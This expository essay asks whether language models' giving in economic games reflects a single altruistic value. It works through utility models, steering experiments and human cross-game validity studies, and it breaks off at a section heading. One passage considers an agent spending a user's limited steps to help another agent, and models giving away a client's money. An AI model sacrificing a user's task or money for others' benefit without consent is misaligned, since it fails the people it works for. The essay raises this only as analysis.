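# Cross-task consistency as evidence that a model holds one unified value

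## Background: economic games, measured generosity and the claim of a general value

Economic games are short decision tasks in which one player's choice changes how much money another player receives. Economists and psychologists use them to study generosity, trust and cooperation in people, partly because giving money away in a game costs the player something, unlike ticking "I am generous" on a questionnaire. In recent years, researchers have given the same games to language models. The models usually share, and many give a stranger about half when they can split $100 however they like. They are often generous in other games too.

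Some studies have gone from measuring a model's generosity in economic games to calling the model altruistic. In *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 play six games, thirty times in each role, and compared their answers with those of 88,595 people, mostly students. GPT-4 offered exactly half every time it had to split a sum with someone. Neither model ever chose to give, return or contribute nothing, though many people did. Where the chatbots differed from people, the researchers placed them toward "the more altruistic and cooperative end of the distribution". *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) ran the same games on five families of chatbots and also judged them more altruistic than humans, but noted that some behaved inconsistently from game to game.

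Altruism here means giving weight to another's gain for its own sake, to the detriment of oneself or one's goals. To call a model altruistic in general is to say that it has a unified value, a single disposition that helps produce its choices across many different tasks. Alternatively, it may have separate habits, such as one for splitting money and another for group projects, that each happen to look kind. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw much the same contrast in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. A model that makes an altruistic choice in one game may have learned a general pattern for social decisions, or it may only be responding to cues specific to that game.

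### The four games

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to a second player, who has no say. A dictator who cared only about money would give nothing. Since the recipient can't punish or repay the dictator, researchers usually treat the size of the gift as a measure of altruism.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Researchers usually take the offer as a measure of fairness, and the smallest offer the responder will accept as a measure of spite or readiness to punish unfairness. But a greedy proposer who fears rejection also has a reason to offer a good deal, so the offer is harder to interpret than a gift in the dictator game.

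In the trust game, an investor decides how much of a sum to send to a second player, the banker. The experimenter triples this amount, and the banker decides how much of the tripled money to send back. The first transfer is the standard measure of trust, and researchers interpret the second as reciprocity, fairness or altruism.

The public goods game is usually played in groups of four. Each player receives the same sum and decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally among the players, regardless of what each contributed. In the version Mei and colleagues used, every player gets back half of the group's total contribution, so a player who puts in $1 loses 50 cents and each of the other three gains 50 cents. Researchers interpret contributions as cooperation, and often also as altruism.

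The payoffs in public goods games vary from study to study. Milinski (2026), in *Economic Games*, an encyclopedia entry, describes a game in which the experimenter doubles the pot, which gives a group of four the same return as in Mei and colleagues' version. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, pays each of four players 40% of the pot instead of 50%, which makes generosity somewhat more expensive.

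Convention largely determines what each game is said to measure. Mei and colleagues give every game a one-line interpretation, such as "This involves altruism" for the dictator game, and *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) reprints these lines word for word. Other researchers are more cautious. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which compares models with human judgement and choice, lists fairness norms and concern for self-image alongside altruism as common explanations of a dictator's gift.

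In *Economic Games*, a guide for researchers, Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021) analyze the motives that can drive choices in each game. On their analysis, a dictator may give out of fairness, which would lead to an even split, or out of altruism, which would lead to giving everything. An investor in the trust game may send money out of altruism or to increase what the two players earn together, but also out of greed, if the investor expects to get back more than they sent. Few games offer a choice that fits only one motive, so researchers who want to isolate a motive usually have to combine games, or variants of the same game, and compare what a player does in each.

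### How much people and models give

In *Dictator games* (2011), Engel pooled more than a hundred experiments and found that human dictators gave away about 28% of their money on average. Bin Tareaf still uses that figure as the human benchmark. Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann re-analysed Engel's data in 2014 and found the results robust, with one important exception. They found that people give less when they can also take money from the recipient, an effect Engel had not found significant. Thielmann and colleagues report that about a third of people keep everything, a third give something but less than half, and a third give half or more.

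Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a small model that Meta released in 2024 and whose internal workings anyone can inspect. Zhang and colleagues told it that it was a decision maker paired with another player and asked it to divide $100, answering only with a whole number. Without any instruction to be generous or selfish, it gave the other player 46.4% on average.

The gap between 28% and 46.4% is large, but the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. Engel's is an average across many different people, while Zhang and colleagues' is an average across one model's possible answers. The stakes also differ. In a typical human experiment, the dictator keeps whatever money is left. Mei and colleagues could not pay their chatbots, so they asked how the chatbots would behave. A model that answers "50" gives up money only in the scenario the prompt describes. Its answer can still be evidence, since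 a value might show itself in imagined cases as well as real ones, but it lacks the real stakes that made economists trust games over questionnaires.

### Constructs and validity

A construct is an unobserved property, such as altruism, that a researcher designs a test to measure. A teacher cannot observe children's arithmetic skill directly, for example, but can test it with written sums, oral questions, or word problems. If the children who do well on one of these tests also do well on the others, the tests have convergent validity, meaning that different measures of the same construct agree.

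Now suppose that scores on the word problems correlate as strongly with the children's reading scores as with their worksheet scores. The word-problem test then has poor discriminant validity, which requires that a measure not agree strongly with measures of other constructs. Because the test partly measures reading, a teacher who used it to pick a maths team would choose some children who read well but are weak at maths.

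Both checks apply to a model's generosity. If gifts in the dictator game measure altruism, they should correlate with other supposed measures of altruism, such as contributions in the public goods game. They should correlate less closely with other tendencies, such as a liking for even splits or giving whatever answer the prompt seems to suggest. High averages in several games don't establish either pattern. A model that always answered "half each" when asked to divide something would look generous in all four games, and a researcher who saw only the averages could not tell it from a model with some regard for the other player.

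Thielmann and colleagues are less cautious about what a single choice shows. They argue that a choice in a game directly expresses a preference, and that this preference is the construct being measured. They contrast this with inferring prejudice from reaction times or self-esteem from a questionnaire, and they treat what causes the preference as a separate issue. This seems right for a single game, since a player who gives $40 did prefer to give $40 in that game. But calling the player altruistic makes a claim about why they gave, and usually about how they would act in other situations. The choice does not directly measure either.

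### How a language model produces a choice

A language model works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or numbers. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A program then picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. When the answer must be a single whole number, the model's "choice" in a dictator game is only a few tokens long, often just one.

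Researchers turn this into a score in different ways. Mei and colleagues ran each game thirty times and Xie and colleagues collected fifty answers per game, so their results are distributions of actual replies. Zhang and colleagues instead took the ten most likely next tokens, kept those that were valid amounts between 0 and 100, rescaled their probabilities to sum to one, and computed the weighted average. The figure of 46.4% is an average calculated this way, so the model may never have answered "46".

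Llama-3.1-8B processes a prompt through 32 layers to produce its output probabilities. At each layer, the model computes about four thousand numbers, called activations, for every token in the text. These numbers define a point in a space with about four thousand dimensions, just as two coordinates define a point on a map. Every prompt therefore puts the model at some point in that space.

A direction is a line in the space of activations along which some property of the input or output varies. To find one for giving, Zhang and colleagues ran two versions of the dictator prompt. One included "You are a generous decision maker", and the other replaced "generous" with "selfish". Because the rest of the text was identical, any difference between the two sets of activations must come from that word. They filtered out the parts of the difference that did not persist under rewording, which left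 a direction that runs roughly from selfish answers toward generous ones.

Steering is adding a multiple of a direction to a model's activations to see how its output changes. A researcher replaces the activations **h** at a layer with

**h** + α**f**

where **f** is the direction and the number α sets how hard to push and which way. In this case a positive α pushes toward the generous side, a negative one toward the selfish side, and α = 0 leaves the model alone. The prompt stays the same throughout, so a change in the answer comes from the push. A direction that affects behaviour in several tasks is a shared direction, and Zhang and colleagues report that theirs moved choices in all four games.

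A shared direction might represent fairness, or playing a generous character, just as well as a unified value of generosity. Either alternative would raise sharing in several games without any regard for the other player's gain, so what looks like one cause of many choices may not be generosity.

### What hangs on the claim

If one general altruistic value lies behind a model's gifts in four games, there is some reason to expect it to affect the model's behavior in settings nobody has tested, such as negotiating for a client or deciding how much effort to put into a stranger's problem. Separate habits would not support such predictions. A habit of splitting $100 evenly suggests that the model would also split $80 evenly, and perhaps not much more.

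People have already made predictions of the wider sort. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *ChatGPT acts more altruistically, cooperatively than humans* (2024), a news item about the chatbot experiments, Mei suggests that the models may suit roles in negotiation, dispute resolution, customer service and caregiving. None of the six games involved any of these. The suggestion depends on the models having a disposition general enough to carry over from dividing money with an anonymous partner to tasks as different as looking after a patient.

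Even among economic games, two models can look equally generous in one and behave very differently in another. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 a hundred times per game. In the dictator game, GPT-4o gave 49.6% on average and DeepSeek-V3 gave 48.8%. They also played the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players earns more by defecting whatever the other does, though both earn more if both cooperate. GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of the 100 trials and DeepSeek-V3 in 3. In an all-or-nothing public goods game, GPT-4o cooperated in 96 trials and DeepSeek-V3 in 23.

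Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows a similar inconsistency within a single model. It gave 46.4% as a dictator but sent only 16.4% as an investor in the trust game, even though the other player receives three dollars for every dollar sent. Some apparent cooperation also depends on the layout of the prompt, which should not affect regard for another player's gain. Bin Tareaf tested twelve models and found that reversing the order of the two available actions cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

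The order effect is hard to reconcile with any stable value, at least in that model. The differences between games are weaker evidence against one. Games vary in how much giving costs and how much it helps the other player, and in some the outcome also depends on what the other player does next. An altruist could reasonably share in one game and hold back in another, so uneven behaviour counts against a unified value only where it differs from what that value predicts.

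## Writing down what one altruistic value predicts in each game

Whether uneven giving counts against a unified value depends on how uneven an altruist's giving ought to be. To work that out, economists write a player's values as a utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome, and predict that the player will choose the outcome with the highest score. The simplest altruistic version is

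U = own payoff + *w* × others' payoffs

The weight *w* is how much a player values a dollar for someone else relative to a dollar for themselves. A selfish player has *w* = 0, and a player with *w* = 1 cares only about the total payoff. Suppose a player has *w* = 0.5, so a stranger's dollar counts half as much as the player's own, and starts each game with $100.

### One weight, several games

In the standard dictator game, the altruist loses $1 for each dollar it gives away and values the recipient's gain at only $0.50. It therefore gives nothing, just as a selfish player would.

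The answer can change if the experimenter multiplies the gift. With a multiplier of 4, each dollar given delivers $4 to the recipient. The altruist values that at $2, and so now gives all $100. With a multiplier of 0.25, each dollar delivers 25 cents, which the altruist values at $0.125, and the altruist again gives nothing. Zhang and colleagues used both multipliers when they tested their steering direction outside the standard game.

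In the public goods game with four players and a doubled pot, a player who contributes $1 loses 50 cents, while the other three gain $1.50 between them. The change in utility is −0.5 + 1.5*w*, or +0.25, so the altruist contributes all $100. But at the 40% return that Bin Tareaf used, the change is −0.6 + 1.2*w*, which is zero, so the altruist is indifferent. The result also depends on whether *w* applies to the other players' total gain or to their average gain. If it applies to the average, the change in the original game is −0.5 + 0.5*w*, or −0.25, and the same altruist contributes nothing. *Giving According to GARP* (Andreoni and Miller, 2002), a study of how people respond to the price of giving, uses the average when it extends its results to public goods games.

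In the trust game, an investor who expects nothing back loses $1 for every $3 the banker gains. An altruist with *w* = 0.5 values those $3 at $1.50, so as an investor they would send all $100. The banker faces a standard dictator game, because each dollar returned gives the investor only $1. An altruist with the same *w* would therefore return nothing as a banker.

For an altruistic ultimatum responder, accepting an offer of *s* dollars is worth *s* + 0.5(100 − *s*), or 50 + 0.5*s*, and rejecting it is worth zero. The altruist therefore accepts every offer, even an offer of nothing, because the proposer still keeps the $100. Rejecting a low offer may be fair-minded, but it isn't altruistic under this formula. This fits poorly with Zhang and colleagues' finding that steering Llama toward generosity raised the smallest offer it would accept.

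A fixed *w* predicts that a player will give more readily where giving is cheaper, so equal giving across games is the wrong test. For each dollar that others receive, giving costs the player 25 cents in the dictator game with a multiplier of 4, about 33 cents in the trust and public goods games, $1 in the standard dictator game and $4 in the dictator game with a multiplier of 0.25. A player with *w* = 0.3 gives only at the lowest of these prices, and a player with *w* = 2 gives at all but the highest. No value of *w* leads a player to give at a higher price and refuse at a lower one, so that pattern would count against this kind of altruism.

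### Two rival rules

A player might instead try to equalise payoffs. If the multiplier is *m*, a dictator who gives *g* keeps 100 − *g* and the recipient gets *mg*. The two payoffs are equal when *g* = 100/(1 + *m*), which means giving 50 in the standard game, 20 when the multiplier is 4 and 80 when it is 0.25. The equaliser gives less when the multiplier is higher because a smaller gift closes the gap.

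The best-known formula for this motive comes from Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). For two players it is

U = own payoff − α × (how far one is behind) − β × (how far one is ahead)

where α works as an envy weight and β as a guilt weight. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. If α = 1, a responder who accepts *s* dollars out of 100 gets *s* − (100 − 2*s*), or 3*s* − 100. That is below zero for any offer under $33.30, so the responder prefers to reject and leave both players with nothing.

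A dictator who dislikes inequality won't always give enough to remove it. Each dollar given closes the gap by 1 + *m* dollars, so giving is worthwhile only if β is above 1/(1 + *m*). That threshold is 0.5 in the standard game, 0.2 with a multiplier of 4 and 0.8 with a multiplier of 0.25. Fehr and Schmidt, working from ultimatum game data, assumed that people have guilt weights (β) of 0, 0.25 or 0.6. Even a player with the highest of these weights would give 50 in the standard game, 20 with the multiplier of 4 and nothing with the multiplier of 0.25. A player who gives 80 in that last game must have a higher β than anyone in their assumed population.

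The other rival rule is simply to give half of whatever one has. It takes no account of what the recipient gets.

The table compares the altruist with both rules and a selfish player. The equaliser has α = 1 and β above 0.8. In the trust game, the investor expects nothing back and the banker starts with nothing.

| Decision, with $100 to start | Altruist (*w* = 0.5) | Equaliser | Always half | Selfish |
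|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator, each dollar worth 1 to the recipient | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Dictator, each dollar worth 4 | 100 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Dictator, each dollar worth 0.25 | 0 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| Public goods, four players, pot doubled | 100 | What it expects the others to put in | 50 | 0 |
| Trust, investor | 100 | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| Ultimatum, responder | Accepts every offer | Rejects below 33.3 | No prediction | Accepts anything above 0 |

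In the standard dictator game, the altruist looks selfish and the equaliser looks like someone who always gives half. A multiplier of 4 separates all four players. A multiplier of 0.25 separates the equaliser from the half-giver, but the altruist still looks selfish.

In *Uncovering the Fairness of AI*, Dodivers and Rafaï (2025) ran this kind of test on two versions of ChatGPT. Earlier researchers had found that ChatGPT-3.5 tends to give away half and had called this fairness. After varying the multiplier, Dodivers and Rafaï concluded that half was only a focal point, a number that stands out as an obvious answer. The more advanced ChatGPT-4o made choices that fitted altruism better than a dislike of inequality. The standard game could not have distinguished between the two explanations for either model.

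Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave an average of 46.4% as a dictator but only 16.4% as an investor. No linear altruist would do this, because anyone who cares enough to give in the standard dictator game should send everything when the money triples. The table's predictions for an equaliser, 50% and 25%, are much closer. Two averages from one model can't establish why it gave these amounts, but they could reflect a fairly consistent preference for equality.

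### Sorting people by the price of giving

Andreoni and Miller tried this approach on 176 students from economics courses. Each student divided tokens with an anonymous partner on eight or eleven different budgets. A token was worth between one and four points, depending on the budget and who received it, so giving the partner one point meant giving up between a quarter of a point and four points. Each point was worth ten cents, and the experimenters paid out one randomly chosen decision per student.

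They first tested whether any stable set of preferences could explain each student's choices. Under GARP, the generalized axiom of revealed preference, someone who picks A when B was available should not later pick B when A was available with money to spare. The full axiom extends this to chains of choices. Only three students violated the axiom by more than a small margin. Simulated players choosing at random on the eight-budget version violated it 78% of the time.

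About 23% of the students kept everything at every price, and 14% always equalised payoffs. Another 6% gave the tokens to whichever player would get more from them, as the linear formula predicts for *w* = 1. Andreoni and Miller assigned everyone else to the nearest of these three types, which brought the shares to 47% selfish or nearly so, 30% equalisers and 22% who favoured the larger combined payoff.

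To describe the students in between, they used a more flexible formula:

U = (*a* × own^ρ + (1 − *a*) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *a* measures selfishness and ρ measures how readily the player trades one person's payoff for the other's. With ρ = 1, the formula reduces to the linear altruist, with *w* = (1 − *a*)/*a*. As ρ becomes very negative, the formula approaches the equaliser. Values in between allow partial gifts, which the linear formulas predict poorly. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge the same weakness in their model. It predicts that dictators give either nothing or half, but in one well-known experiment about 60% gave something in between.

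On average, the students passed 37% of their tokens when giving was cheapest and 8.5% when it was most expensive, which looks like ordinary price sensitivity. But the estimates for the in-between groups move in opposite directions. As the price of giving falls from four points to a quarter of a point, the estimated share of tokens given rises from about 2% to 87% in the group leaning toward the larger total, and falls from about 47% to 30% in the group leaning toward equality. A researcher who saw only the averages would describe a moderately altruistic person, but few students behave that way. Average gifts across many language models could mislead in the same way.

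With eight or eleven choices per person, Andreoni and Miller had to pool students into groups to estimate the formula. In *Individual Preferences for Giving*, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005) gave 76 Berkeley undergraduates fifty choices each, shown as lines on a computer screen, which was enough to estimate the formula for each person. Twenty were perfectly selfish, but only two always favoured the larger total and two the equal outcome. The rest fell in between, and most people cared more about raising the total than about reducing the gap. The published version, *Individual Preferences for Giving* (2007), added choices involving three people, to distinguish how much someone will give up for others from how they weigh one other person against another. A single *w* assumes that the player treats all the others alike.

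Fifty choices would be easy to collect from a language model, but a model following a crude habit could pass the consistency test. Always giving half satisfies GARP, because a player maximising the product of the two payoffs would do the same. A model with this habit could therefore get a perfect score, and a plausible utility function would fit its choices. One way to detect the habit is to offer choices with no sum to divide, such as $60 for each player against $50 for oneself and $200 for the other. An altruist would take the second option and an equaliser would take the first, while a habit of halving sums doesn't determine a choice.

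### Beliefs about the other players

In the dictator game, the dictator doesn't need to guess what anyone else will do. In the other games, players with different values can make the same choice because they also have different expectations about what others will do.

In the trust game, a selfish investor who expects to get back more than a third of the tripled money should send all $100, like the altruist. An equaliser who expects nothing back sends $25, but one who expects the banker to split the $300 evenly can send everything and still end up with the same amount as the banker. Sending a lot is therefore weak evidence of altruism unless the researcher knows what the investor expected. Sending very little is stronger evidence against altruism, because an altruist with *w* = 0.5 sends everything whatever the banker is likely to do.

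In the public goods game, a linear altruist can ignore what the others do, because the gain from contributing $1 is always the same. An equaliser's choice depends on what the others contribute. In the four-player game where each player gets back an amount equal to half the total contributions, Fehr and Schmidt prove that if one player is sure to contribute nothing, everyone contributes nothing in equilibrium, however much the other three care about equality. With the mix of guilt weights they assume, only about one in forty randomly chosen groups would have no such player. Low contributions can therefore come from people with strong social values who expect to be exploited.

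Even an altruist's ultimatum offer depends on beliefs about what responders will accept. Suppose, as Fehr and Schmidt do, that 30% of responders accept anything, 30% insist on at least a quarter, 30% on a third and 10% on four-ninths. A selfish proposer does best by offering a third. The altruist with *w* = 0.5 does best by offering $44.40, because the altruist also cares about what the responder loses in a rejection. So the same altruist who gives nothing as a dictator makes a nearly equal offer in the ultimatum game, again with no change in values.

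Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, found that some models offer the responder more than half, a mode they call "altruistic". Fear of rejection is a poor explanation for these offers, at least if responders resemble Fehr and Schmidt's, none of whom would reject half. The offers don't fit the simple formula either, because a linear altruist who cared enough to offer more than half would offer everything.

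Language models may also apply beliefs that are irrelevant to the game. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) fits Fehr and Schmidt's weights to several open models and uses a dictator game in which the recipient can refuse the money, but the dictator then keeps the whole pot. Refusal therefore cannot hurt the dictator, yet Microsoft's Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% partly by saying that offers of 40–50% are commonly accepted. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice, but this reason would make sense in the ultimatum game, which suggests that Phi 4 was answering a more familiar question than the one in the prompt.

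*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) adds limited planning and randomness to the list of confounds. A model may look selfish because it fails to think ahead, or kind because it misjudges the other player. The paper therefore estimates the decision process and the preferences together. A simpler precaution is to remove uncertainty about the other player, for example by telling an investor that the banker cannot return anything. The trust game then becomes a dictator game with a multiplier of 3, and predicting what an altruist would send requires no assumption about trust.

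### What giving costs a model

All of these predictions depend on the player valuing its own payoff. But a language model keeps no money, and Cook and colleagues say that "LLMs don't actually want anything". So a researcher who applies the formula to a model has to decide what "own payoff" means.

Most studies use hypothetical money, which can work as a cost if the model treats it as worth keeping. Varying the price of giving is one way to test this. If a model gives less as giving gets more expensive, the money it keeps seems to affect its choice. Varying the size of the pot is less useful, because the altruist, the equaliser and the half-giver would all offer the same share of any pot. Cook and colleagues found that pot size made almost no difference to the share their models offered, and they took this as a sign of consistent preferences, but that result fits all three.

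Effort may be a more realistic sacrifice for an agent that has a limited number of steps to finish a job. Suppose it has fifty steps and could spend ten of them fixing an error in another agent's work. It loses nothing by helping unless its own job needs more than forty steps, in which case it fails at what it is pursuing, a loss even for an agent that owns nothing. This seems the best candidate for a real sacrifice, since anyone can check whether the job got done. But the job usually belongs to a user, who never agreed to let it fail so that the agent could help another.

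The problem is plainer when the model handles a user's money. Cook and colleagues asked models either to advise a dictator called Player A or to play as Player A. Mistral Small 3.1 and Llama 4 Scout recommended giving away about 1% as advisers and gave about 44% as players. Neither model had any money of its own in either role. The models may be more careful with a client's money than with imaginary money of their own, or the word "advisor" may prompt a different kind of answer. An adviser who gave away half of a client's money would be making the client pay for the gift, which the client might reasonably call bad service. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) examines which splits people find socially appropriate when a model divides money on their behalf.

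Giving is still arguably altruistic when it costs the giver nothing. In the formula, altruism is the weight *w*, and the cost only helps an observer measure it. Someone who presses a free button to send a stranger $100, because they want the stranger to have it, cares about the stranger. And if altruism required a personal sacrifice, a system with no possessions could never be altruistic, no matter what it did or why.

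The objection to the free button is that pressing it reveals little about *w*. A person with *w* = 0.01 presses it as readily as a person with *w* = 1, and so does someone who merely thinks that pressing it is polite. If a model's own payoff counts for nothing and *w* is above zero, it should give the whole $100 at every multiplier, but many models don't. GPT-4 stopped at half in Mei and colleagues' games, and Llama gave only 49.1% on average even when Zhang and colleagues told it that it was generous. Either these models treat imaginary dollars as worth keeping, so giving has some cost, or they follow a rule about splitting money that has little to do with anyone's gain.

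Altruism, as defined here, requires some loss to oneself or to what one is pursuing, and that seems right for a claim about a model's values. Giving without such a loss can support the claim if the model gives more when each dollar does the other player more good, but it doesn't show how much the model would sacrifice for anyone.

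## What human studies found about giving across games and outside them

The formulas for altruists and equalisers assume that a player carries the same values from one game to the next. Researchers have tested this assumption on people for decades, partly with methods that would be hard to copy for a language model. They have asked players' friends and relatives what the players are like, and sent strangers to ask players for help as the players left the lab.

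Most of these studies report correlations across people, which measure whether those who give more than others in one setting also give more than others in the next. A correlation of 1 between two games means that a person's giving in one perfectly predicts their giving in the other, and a correlation of 0 means that it doesn't help at all. The correlation doesn't depend on the average gift, so it can still be 1 if everyone gives $20 less in the trust game than in the dictator game.

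### Agreement between games

The best-known evidence for a general tendency comes from Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014). According to *Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?* (McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues, 2018), 576 people in that study made four cooperative choices, one round each: giving as a dictator, sending money in the trust game, returning money in the trust game and contributing to a public good. They also played a series of punishment games. Peysakhovich and colleagues then ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few unobserved variables, or factors, that could explain the correlations among many scores. The cooperation games loaded on one factor and the punishment games on another.

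Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) concluded that people have a "domain-general and temporally stable inclination towards paying costs to benefit others", which they called the "cooperative phenotype". They thought that choices in some games also depend on what a player expects from others or on a preference for equality.

The separate punishment factor gives the idea some discriminant validity, because people who were careless with money, or who preferred doing something to doing nothing, might have scored high in both kinds of game. People's average cooperation in the games predicted how strongly they endorsed cooperative values, but it didn't predict how often they reported having cooperated outside the games in the past. Past behaviour was the harder test, because people can endorse cooperation without giving anything up.

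Other researchers have also found that people who give more in one game tend to give more in others. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, report typical correlations of around 0.40 between different games, citing Yamagishi and colleagues (2013) among others. When people repeat the same game, the correlation is around 0.70 to 0.80. A person's giving in a game is fairly stable, but perhaps only half of the stable part carries over to a different game.

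*Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* (Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög, 2017) found weaker agreement in a much larger sample of more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. The Norwegians came from a panel recruited through the national population registry, so they were more varied than the usual student volunteers. Dictator gifts and public goods contributions correlated at 0.22 in the Norwegian sample, 0.31 in the American one and about 0.12 in the Swedish and Austrian ones. Among the 915 Norwegians who played both the dictator game and a prisoner's dilemma, the correlation was only 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma also depends on what a player expects the other to do, but a strong general tendency should still have produced more agreement.

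Reigstad and colleagues also compared people's choices about four months apart. Norwegians who had given nothing in the first two games later cooperated at an average rate of about 30%. The rate was about 50% for those who had given something and about 60% for those who had given everything. To measure stability person by person, they used

S = 1 − |later average − earlier average|

where each average runs from 0 to 1. About 71% of people scored above 0.67, which the researchers classed as high stability. This is less impressive than it sounds, because two numbers picked at random between 0 and 1 would pass the same cutoff about 55% of the time. The differences between the three groups are better evidence. They point to a lasting tendency, though a loose one, since people who had given nothing at first were later cooperating at half the rate of those who had given everything.

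In Norway, as in Peysakhovich and colleagues' data, punishment was mostly unrelated to cooperation, but the Norwegians could punish for free. In *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms* (2017), Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie had uninvolved players spend their own points to punish dictators who kept too much. Players who had given more as dictators also spent more on punishment, with correlations between 0.19 and 0.30. This makes punishment a less reliable contrast, because some kinds of punishment seem to belong with cooperation. It doesn't refute the cooperative phenotype, since spending points to punish unfairness towards a stranger is arguably a cooperative act.

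### Separating a general tendency from the games

People can give consistently across games because a broad trait affects their choices in all of them, or because the games are alike. In a typical experiment, the players are anonymous, the experimenter provides the money, and nobody expects to meet again. A person could have a habit specific to this kind of situation and behave differently at home or at work.

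McAuliffe and colleagues approached this problem with a bifactor model, which divides each choice into three parts:

choice = *a* × general factor + *b* × factor specific to that game + error

The general factor affects every game, while each specific factor affects only one. The weights *a* and *b* measure how much each factor matters for a given choice. If a person gives a lot as a dictator in every round but little in the trust game, the model attributes much of that generosity to the dictator game's own factor. Separating a specific factor from random error requires several rounds of each game, and Peysakhovich and colleagues had only one.

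The experiment involved 276 people, mostly students at the University of Miami. Each played six rounds as a dictator, six as a trust game investor and six as the player who returns money. The stakes were small, with dictators splitting at most $1. They then filled in questionnaires about their own altruism, trust and trustworthiness, watched three short charity videos and decided how much of their winnings to donate. Later, friends and relatives filled in the same questionnaires about them. These outside reports are useful because people who want to look good in a lab might both share money and describe themselves as kind.

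A model with one factor for all eighteen choices fitted badly. Three factors, one for each kind of choice, fitted well and correlated with each other at 0.53 to 0.63. McAuliffe and colleagues then used a variant of the bifactor model in which one game has no specific factor. The general factor represents the stable part of play in that game, and play in the other games counts as general to the extent that it correlates with that part. They chose returning money in the trust game for this role, arguing that it involves the widest range of reasons to share. The model would have fitted equally well with either of the other games in that role, so they couldn't use the data to choose. The factor is therefore general partly because they defined it that way, and it may include influences specific to returning money.

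Single games were poor predictors. Dictator gifts correlated at 0.04 with people's own reports of altruism and at 0.03 with reports from people who knew them. The general factor correlated with the same reports at 0.20 and 0.17. It also correlated at about 0.20 with both kinds of report on trust, and at 0.33 with other people's reports of trustworthiness. These correlations are modest, but they suggest that the games had something in common besides their rules.

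At least a week later, 200 of the participants came back and made the same kinds of choices. This time, the general factor mostly failed to predict questionnaire results. Its correlation with self-reported trust fell from 0.21 to zero, and its correlations with altruism were no longer significant. Only its correlation with other people's reports of trustworthiness persisted, at 0.24. Yet people's behaviour was fairly stable, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.71 between the two sessions, so scores can evidently stay stable while losing most of their connection to anything outside the lab.

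McAuliffe and colleagues suspect that experience with the games explains the difference. In daily life, stingy people lose friends, so most people develop a habit of sharing. They may bring this habit to their first session and then learn that nobody in the lab will hold selfishness against them. Giving did fall at the second session, from 36% to 29% of the money in the dictator game and from 54% to 38% of winnings in the charity task. On this account, the general factor in the first session might reflect concern for reputation more than concern for the recipient. McAuliffe and colleagues point to other experiments in which people share much less when nobody can find out that they chose to keep the money.

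The smaller sample could explain some of the missing correlations, but probably not all of them. With 200 people, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20, and the drop for self-reported trust was significant. People's mood on the first day can't explain the whole pattern either, because the friends and relatives gave their reports after the second session. The researchers still treat experience as a plausible hypothesis that needs testing.

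If they are right, it matters for language models, whose training data usually includes many descriptions of these games. Models may therefore resemble experienced players more than first-time ones. A model could then make very stable choices in economic games that have little to do with how it behaves elsewhere.

### Asking for help outside the lab

Questionnaires and reports from friends only indirectly measure field behaviour, which is what people do in a natural setting when they don't think anyone is testing them. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, staged such settings for 363 people at the London School of Economics. Each participant came in on three days of the same week. On the first day, they answered questions about past good deeds, such as giving money to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second, they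 played two versions each of the dictator, ultimatum and trust games, and one public goods game.

On the third day, participants did an unrelated task about consumer products and collected £30 in a fixed set of notes and coins, so everyone left with change. Outside, a research assistant was waiting with one of five requests. When the assistant needed help carrying two bulky boxes to the basement, 88% of people helped. When the assistant had a dead phone battery and asked to borrow their phone, 70% lent it. The other three requests were for money, and 58% of those asked gave to a children's charity, 33% to an environmental charity and 50% to the lab's own research fund.

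Decisions in different games correlated reasonably well with one another. Two-thirds of these correlations were significant (32 of the 48 in a table that lists each pair twice). Only 1 of the 48 correlations between game decisions and behavior in the field was significant, the one between sending money in the trust game and giving to the children's charity. At the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce two or three significant results in 48 tests, so this one may be an accident. Game decisions correlated slightly better with self-reported good deeds, but no correlation there was above 0.2.

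Small samples may explain part of this result, but not all of it. Each field situation involved only 44 to 73 people, and in a group of 50, a true correlation of 0.2 would reach significance less than a third of the time. The boxes were also a poor test, because almost everyone helped, which left little variation to predict. Still, if every true correlation had been 0.2, about a dozen of the 48 should have been significant. The links between these games and these requests were probably weaker than that, if they existed at all.

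The published version of the study, *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019), added a meta-analysis of earlier research. The average correlation between games and field behaviour was 0.14, and 39.7% of the correlations were significant. That is far more than chance would produce, so behaviour in games probably has some connection with behaviour outside them. However, the true average could be below 0.14 because journals are more likely to publish positive results. The 2015 paper also notes that most earlier studies compared one game with one field behaviour, which makes it easier for a chance result to be reported without others to compare it with.

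### Making the game more like the street

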